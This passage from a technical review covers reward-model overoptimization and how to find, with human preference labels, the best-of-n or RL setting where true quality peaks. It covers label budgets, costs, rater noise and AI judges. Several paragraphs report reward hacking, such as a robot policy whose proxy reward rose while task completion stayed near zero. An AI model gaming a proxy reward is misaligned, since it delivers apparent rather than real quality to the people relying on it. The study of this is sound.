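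A different way of scoring the same model's responses nearly removed the decline. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Large prediction errors indicate unusual responses, for which the reward model is less reliable. When they selected the response with the smallest error and ignored the reward model's score, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 81.3% and was 80.3% at n = 512. On the harder tasks, accuracy went from 22.9% to 22.1%. The shape of the curve therefore depends heavily on the scorer, and a team can infer little about the peak for one reward model from the peak for another.

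Robotics experiments have produced more varied curves. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. They scored up to 75 candidate actions at a time with a simulator into which they had deliberately introduced errors. Over all 60 tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without breaking a safety rule rose slightly, from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it reached 49.8%.

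Some groups of tasks behaved differently. In one group that involved avoiding obstacles, safe completion fell from 34% at n = 30 to 14% at n = 50, then partly recovered at n = 75. In a task with a frying pan, the proxy reward of the chosen actions rose by about two thirds while completion stayed near zero. The recovery in the obstacle group would be a second turning point if real, but each point in that group rests on 50 attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they showed the problem clearly. The robot also makes up to 40 selections in one attempt, so the KL formula for a single selection doesn't apply to the whole attempt.

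Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower true quality. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. It still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n never gets worse on average as n grows. Wahi also describes a case where revising a prompt to use an automatic judge's favorite vocabulary raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's ability to identify defects did not change.

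Rafailov and colleagues found the usual rise and fall when they trained models directly on preference pairs. But quality can also fall from the start, as it did in the legal-reasoning run, and most of the curves Gui and colleagues measured were still rising or level at n = 32. A human study should therefore be able to conclude that the starting model is best, or that quality hasn't peaked within the range it can test.

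### What the methods do on the wrong curve

In the example with two turning points, the methods fail in different ways. The table assumes perfect measurements and a range from n = 1 to n = 1,024, where the best choice is n = 1,024.

| Method | What happens | Quality at the chosen n |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n law fitted at n = 6 and 1,024 | The fitted curve bends upwards, so the method reports no peak and the largest n looks best | 1.00 |
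| Golden-section search | n = 5 beats n = 25, so the search discards everything above 25 and ends near n = 2 | 0.50 |
| OSUB, starting at n = 4 | It moves to n = 2 and stays, because both neighbours are worse | 0.50 |
| HedgeTune, searching from n = 3 upwards | It returns the trough between n = 14 and n = 15 | 0.18 |
| Dueling bandit that ignores the order of the settings | It finds n = 1,024 | 1.00 |

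The formula gives the right answer by luck, because a slightly different far setting, such as n = 15, would have made the curve appear to bend down. Golden-section search goes wrong in the first comparison and never tests the upper range again. HedgeTune's equation holds at troughs as well as peaks. If the search started from n = 1 instead, it would find a positive slope at both ends of the range and might report no turning point. The unordered bandit assumes nothing about the curve's shape, which makes it safe but also means it needs more labels.

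If quality declines from the start, the best-of-n law gives a negative α and correctly places the peak at the starting model. The reinforcement learning law can't describe this case with a positive β, because its slope is always positive close to the origin. The fitted curve therefore has a small, false peak at a very short distance. A search moves down to its lowest setting, which is the right choice only if the experimenter has included the starting model among the candidates.

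If quality is still rising at the largest setting, the search ends there and Fieller's interval for the peak has no upper limit. The experimenter should report that result as is and choose the setting based on the cost of generating responses. Unless a long plateau hides a narrow peak, its main harm is wasted labels, since all points on it are nearly equally good.

### Checks that would reveal the problem

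The easiest check for a decline is to compare the highest measured quality with the quality at the largest n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports both numbers for curves up to n = 32. A large difference suggests a decline, but the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. With eight settings and 400 labels each, the difference would average 0.14 in log-odds even if the curve were flat. Comparing the apparent best setting with the largest n on new labels removes this bias.

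An experimenter can check for a single peak without a formula by looking for a setting that performs clearly worse than both a lower setting and a higher one. With 400 labels per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 0.14. Because there are many possible pairs to compare, a dip would have to be about 0.4 deep, or ten percentage points of win rate, to be detected. The settings also have to be close enough together for one to fall inside the dip.

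A lack-of-fit test checks a formula by using measurements at more settings than the formula has coefficients. With two coefficients and four settings, the experimenter fits the curve, divides each squared residual by the variance of that setting's estimate, and adds up the four results. If the formula is right, the total exceeds 5.99 5% of the time. Three settings are enough for a test, but a fourth helps distinguish a curve that falls too steeply at the end from one that rises too slowly at the start.

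The number of labels needed depends greatly on the question. The first three rows below assume that the worked curve is correct and that the experimenter tests a wrong formula. The last row assumes that the reinforcement learning law is correct, with a peak height of 0.6. Each setting gets an equal share of the labels, and the test has an 80% chance of rejecting the wrong formula.

| Wrong formula under test | Settings | Total labels |
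|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in KL instead of d | n = 4, 16, 64, 1,024 | 2,300 |
| Logarithmic law for best-of-n | n = 4, 16, 64, 1,024 | 28,000 |
| Logarithmic law for best-of-n | n = 4, 30, 1,024, 46,000 | 8,200 |
| Quadratic in d for reinforcement learning | 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the peak's distance | 2,300 |

A moderately funded human study could thus determine whether quality follows the square root of KL or KL itself. Telling the two formulas apart for best-of-n is much harder, because they differ mainly far beyond the peak, and each further step along the d axis requires many times more responses. Reinforcement learning is better suited to testing them. If the peak is at a KL of 10, going four times as far along the d axis means reaching a KL of 160, which Stiennon and colleagues exceeded in 2020.

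The last row leaves out variation between training runs. Checkpoints from one run share that run's random variation, so a decline in one run might not occur in the next. A convincing study would collect labels at the same four distances in several independent runs, use the same prompts and randomly assigned raters throughout, and repeat the experiment with at least one other reward model. It should also choose the formula before collecting any labels, as Gao and colleagues did before their test at n = 60,000. If neither law fits the human labels, a wide sweep followed by direct comparisons would be safer than fitting a third formula to the same data.

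## What a label budget can establish near a flat peak

Even if human judgment produces a single peak, finding its exact position may not be worth the money. On the worked curve, every n from 8 to 128 wins at least 48.7% of direct comparisons with the best setting, so few users would notice which one a developer shipped. Fitting a formula can locate the peak precisely with about a thousand labels, if the formula is right. Methods that assume less can take hundreds of thousands of labels, and locating the peak improves the product by only a fraction of a percentage point.

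Detecting a gap g at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 31.4/g² direct labels. The table applies this formula to n = 32, the best of the eight settings. The last column assumes that both settings draw on the same pool of responses, so raters skip prompts where both settings return the same response.

| Compared with n = 32 | Gap in log-odds | Win rate of n = 32 | Labels, separate responses | Labels, shared pool |
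|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4 | 0.145 | 53.6% | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| n = 8 | 0.053 | 51.3% | 11,000 | 6,200 |
| n = 16 | 0.010 | 50.3% | 290,000 | 72,000 |
| n = 64 | 0.012 | 50.3% | 210,000 | 53,000 |
| n = 128 | 0.041 | 51.0% | 19,000 | 11,000 |
| n = 1,024 | 0.192 | 54.8% | 860 | 810 |

The gap in reward between the peak and a nearby point shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The number of labels needed to detect that gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many labels.

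### What 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels can reach

A larger label budget affects the four goals from the beginning very differently. In the table below, the rows that use a formula assume the best-of-n law and labels at n = 6 and n = 1,024. The sweep divides the labels equally among n = 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 1,024, compares each setting with the starting model, and picks the one with the highest measured quality.

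| | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that quality has fallen by n = 1,024 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Average value loss, formula | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Average value loss, sweep | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Typical error in d*, formula | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| Typical error in d*, local fit | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| Name the best of the eight settings | No | No | About an even chance, with a shared pool |

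For a developer choosing what to ship, 1,000 labels are nearly enough. The crude sweep loses 0.033 in log-odds on average, about 0.8 percentage points of win rate, and using 10,000 labels recovers less than half a point. The formula gives smaller losses, but its figures for the larger budgets aren't believable. If the true curve has the moderate cubic term considered earlier, the fitted peak stays about 0.08 too high however many labels the study collects, which leaves a value loss of about 0.0016. That loss hardly matters to a developer, but the error in the peak's location matters a great deal to a researcher measuring how the peak moves with reward model size. With 10,000 labels, the researcher would report an error of 0.04 when the fitted peak is actually off by about 0.08.

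860 labels are enough to show that quality has fallen only if the team already knows to compare n = 32 with n = 1,024. It usually won't know this, so 2,000 or 3,000 labels is a more realistic budget for detecting the fall.

Naming the best setting is the one goal that I would expect most teams to drop if they saw the bill.

Even with a shared pool, confirming that n = 32 beats both neighbours takes 125,000 labels for an 80% chance of success on each comparison. It is more useful to show that the chosen setting is within some tolerance of its rivals. If two settings are equal, about 24.7/ε² labels give an 80% chance of showing, at a one-sided 5% level, that one is at most ε worse than the other. With ε = 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points, each rival needs about 2,500 labels, so 10,000 labels could cover comparisons with n = 8, 16, 64 and 128.

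The strongest argument for finding the exact peak is scale. Across a billion responses, a gain of 0.26 percentage points means users would prefer the answer in 2.6 million more cases. But n = 32 also takes twice as much computation per response as n = 16. When labels can't show which of two values of n is better, the smaller one is the sensible choice because it takes less computation. In reinforcement learning, serving takes the same computation at every checkpoint, but an earlier checkpoint is still safer because rare defects in the reward model do more damage under heavier optimization.

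### What a label costs

Dubois and colleagues paid about $0.30 per comparison in 2023, at a median of $21 an hour, which works out to less than a minute to read two answers. Recent prices are for simpler tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per label for judging whether short TikTok comments were hateful. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers labelled each example for a total of about £0.41, or £0.14 per label.

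Discarding answers can more than double the price of each usable label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), having crowdworkers decide whether "they" was singular or plural cost $0.41 per example. The researchers kept only some workers' answers but had to pay everyone, so each usable example cost $0.93.

At a plausible $0.30 to $0.93 per label, 1,000 labels cost $300 to $930 and 10,000 cost $3,000 to $9,300. Distinguishing n = 16 from n = 32 with separate responses would cost $87,000 to $270,000. Long answers would cost more to label, because three minutes of a rater's time at $21 an hour costs $1.05.

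### How much information a label carries

People often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rate fits a simple model in which each vote departs at random from the person's settled preference 20% of the time, since two votes then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such noise shrinks every margin to 60% of its size and multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.8. The worked curve describes the votes people cast, so its label counts already include this noise.

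Agreement between different people varies with the task. It was close to 80% on 300 response pairs in *TaP* (2025). In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new annotators working without AI tools matched the original human labels 76 to 81% of the time.

High agreement has an awkward consequence for anyone who collects several votes on the same pair of responses. If two raters agree with probability a, and the settings are about equally good, the correlation between their votes is ρ = 2a - 1. With m votes per pair, N labels are worth only

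N/(1 + (m - 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 73% agreement, 1,000 labels are worth 685 with two votes per pair and 352 with five. New prompts are therefore better than repeat votes unless the responses are very expensive to generate.

Using too few raters causes a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Suppose each rater has a personal peak, and these peaks have a mean of d = 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across the wider population. With 16 raters, the number Dubois and colleagues used, the average of their peaks estimates the population mean with a standard error of 0.075. More labels from the same 16 people don't reduce this error. Under the formula, increasing the labels from 10,000 to 100,000 would only lower the total error in d* from 0.087 to 0.076. Dubois and colleagues also chose their raters from 34 candidates by how often they agreed with the researchers, which makes the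 labels more consistent but narrows whose preferences they represent. An analyst can account for both kinds of repetition by resampling whole raters and whole prompts, instead of single labels, when computing standard errors.

### Labels that arrive in batches

Most of the adaptive methods choose a new comparison after every label, but commercial labels arrive in batches. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over a typical six-week contract, and puts the cost of a smaller contract at around $500,000. Teams throw out more of the data from the early weeks, which go partly to calibration. Mittal, Ma and colleagues plan for only a few batches in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) because even large online platforms often can't run a policy that updates continuously.

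In 1966, Avriel and Wilde worked out how to find a single peak with several simultaneous measurements per round. Their later paper, *Golden Block Search for the Maximum of Unimodal Functions*, gives a method that doesn't require knowing the number of measurements in advance and becomes golden-section search when each round has one measurement.

A simple batched search measures three evenly spaced settings and keeps the interval between the best setting's two neighbours. The next batch adds two settings, each halfway between the best setting and one of those neighbours, and the process repeats. Each batch halves the interval, so six weekly batches shrink it to 1/64 of its original length using 13 settings. Golden-section search, with two settings in the first week and one in each later week, would only shrink it to 1/18 in the same time.

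On the worked curve, the first three settings are at n of about 3, 11 and 76. The curve's height differs by only 0.011 between the upper two, too little for a realistic first batch to show which is better. But the search keeps the peak either way. If n = 76 looks better, it keeps everything above 11; if n = 11 looks better, it keeps everything from 3 to 76. Later batches have to compare settings on the same flat top as any other search, so two or three rounds are usually enough.

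Using the first batch's results to choose the second also complicates the error bars. Flournoy, May and Tommasi (2018), in *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models*, studied experiments with a small first stage and a large second one. Chance in the first stage affects how informative the later settings are, so the final estimate follows a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads. The usual standard error formula assumes one spread. Simulating the entire procedure, including the choice of the second batch, gives more accurate error bars.

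A team has to save checkpoints during a reinforcement learning run, before it knows which ones will matter. If raters later find that quality peaked between steps 40 and 80, a team that saved no checkpoints between those steps would have to train again, and the new run might peak elsewhere. For best-of-n, the equivalent precaution is to save the scored pool of responses.

The reward model should also stay fixed during the search. Teams often retrain it as preference data comes in, and Lambert notes that data collection for Meta's Llama 2 language model had 14 stages. Retraining moves the peak, so a six-week search may precisely locate the peak for a reward model no longer in use. Running a 10,000-label search 14 times would cost $42,000 even at $0.30 a label, so a rough search after each retraining makes more sense than one exact search.

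### Checking results before the labels run out

Stopping as soon as one setting looks clearly better raises the error rate, because each extra look at the data is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times with intervals designed for a single check. At a nominal error rate of 5%, between 30% and 51% of runs produced at least one false statement. Checking in weekly batches does less harm, but six evenly spaced looks at one comparison still raise the error rate from 5% to about 15%.

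A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remains valid however often the experimenter checks the results. Khosravi and Huo build theirs from imaginary bets. To test whether n = 32 beats n = 1,024, the experimenter starts with $1 and bets a fraction λ of the money on n = 32 before each label. A win for n = 32 multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 - λ. If the settings are equally good, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every label and declare n = 32 better on reaching $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim. To get the confidence sequence, the experimenter runs the same kind of bet against every possible win rate and keeps the rates whose bets haven't reached $20.

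This freedom requires a modest number of extra labels. With the best stake for this comparison, about 10% of the money, the bet reaches $20 after roughly 650 labels on average. Nobody knows the best stake beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of five gamblers with stakes from 3 to 50%, which raises the number of labels needed to at most about 1,100. For n = 32 against n = 16, even the best stake would take 220,000 labels. Their full method ranks models that all answer the same test items, so it doesn't cover adaptively chosen pairs. However, the bet on a single pair requires only that prompts are drawn randomly and the stake is fixed before each label.

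### Why the winning setting looks too good

The setting with the highest measured quality usually ranks first partly by chance, so its measured quality tends to be too high. With 1,000 labels in the sweep described earlier, each setting's estimate has a standard error of about 0.17. The top setting's measured quality averages 0.80 in log-odds, while its true quality averages 0.58. A team would report a win rate of 69% over the starting model when the true rate is 64%. With 10,000 labels, the overestimate falls to 0.06, or about 1.4 percentage points.

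Fresh labels remove this bias, because noise in them did not affect which setting was chosen, provided the team reports the result from the fresh labels alone. Pooling 143 old labels with 400 new ones would bring back about a quarter of the bias. The new labels should also come from new prompts, since a setting may have been chosen because the original prompts happened to suit it.

### What an AI judge can save

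A language model can compare the same responses for much less money, though not always. For the TikTok comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001 per label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, close to the cost of human labels.

Relying on a judge alone introduces bias. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals based only on one AI judge of translations contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Collecting more judgments narrows the interval around the wrong value. In a search for a peak, the bias probably also changes along the curve, because the judge may overrate the same responses that the reward model overrates.

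Prediction-powered inference uses the judge without trusting it. The judge votes on a large set of comparisons, people vote on a small random part, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ - (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ - Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the win rate according to the judge, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's vote and the human vote on the jth of the m comparisons that have both. The judge's bias enters both terms and cancels, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is.

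Correcting a judge's votes with human labels isn't necessarily more precise than using the human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences. At that rate, if two settings are evenly matched, the difference between the judge's vote and a human vote has a variance of 0.317, compared with 0.25 for the human vote alone. The unweighted correction would therefore need 27% more human labels than ignoring the judge to reach the same precision. The analyst can fix this by multiplying the judge's votes by a weight below one, estimated from the data. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that with the best weight and plentiful judge votes, the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. At 68.34% agreement the correlation is 0.37, so the saving is 13%. At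 80% agreement it would be 36%.

Newer judges may agree with people more often, but human inconsistency limits how many human labels they can save. Even a judge that gave the exact share of people who would prefer each response couldn't predict one person's vote. If two raters agree with probability a on evenly matched settings, the saving can't exceed 2a - 1, which is 46% at 73% agreement. With that saving, separating n = 16 from n = 32 would still take more than 150,000 human labels.

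The largest recent gains come from simulations. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, ranked ten language models using 10,000 simulated human votes. Comparing random pairs, they correctly certified the top model in 38% of runs. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding an AI judge's votes on 30,000 further prompts raised it to 74%. A reward model supplied the simulated votes by choosing the response it scored higher and counting near-equal scores as ties. It always gives the same vote on a given pair, so its votes could be easier for an AI judge to predict than real people's.

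Their results also show that adaptive sampling can spoil the analysis. When they concentrated votes on the leading models and ignored the unequal sampling, nominal 90% intervals for score differences had coverage as low as 40%. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability raised coverage to 88%. This weighting requires every pair to keep some chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues prove that, when human votes are noisy, estimates lose the usual rate of precision if that chance shrinks to zero.

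*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to an adaptive search with a judge. Its method looks for the best of several configurations of a customer service system. It gets an AI score for every output, then decides whether to pay for a human check, with example prices of $0.01 per score and $0.20 per check. It mainly checks cases that could change the decision and weights them by their probability of selection. It can stop early and can handle human results that arrive late. A peak search would need human checks at heavily optimized settings as well as mild ones, because the judge's error at n = 4 is a poor guide to its error at n = 1,024.

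Two further changes save labels with little extra effort. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that testing systems on different inputs instead of the same ones raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16 to 181%, depending on the dataset, so every setting should be tested on the same prompts. Where a task has a correct answer, Ao and colleagues point out that one human-verified label can be used to score the outputs of every configuration. For example, one verified solution to a math problem could be used to grade the responses at all values of n.

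### No direct test with people

No published study seems to have located an overoptimization peak by choosing settings adaptively from human labels. Dubois and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge outputs from settings fixed in advance. Moskovitz and colleagues searched adaptively but measured quality with automatic metrics, and Mohankumar and Khapra replayed existing human judgments of systems that don't lie on a curve. The savings claimed for adaptive designs on this problem are therefore predictions from theory and simulation.

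A search with 10,000 labels would cost a few thousand dollars, so cost doesn't explain the gap. Proving that one search method beats another is harder, because the differences are small. At 1,000 labels, the formula and the sweep differ in average value loss by about 0.028, and detecting a difference of that size between two chosen settings takes 40,000 direct comparisons, far more than either search used. It would be better to collect one large bank of labels across the whole curve and replay each method on it many times. With 100,000 labels spread over the sweep's seven settings, each setting's estimated quality would have a standard error of 0.018. That is too coarse to identify the exact peak but precise enough to show which methods reliably land near it. The labels would cost about $30,000 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid.
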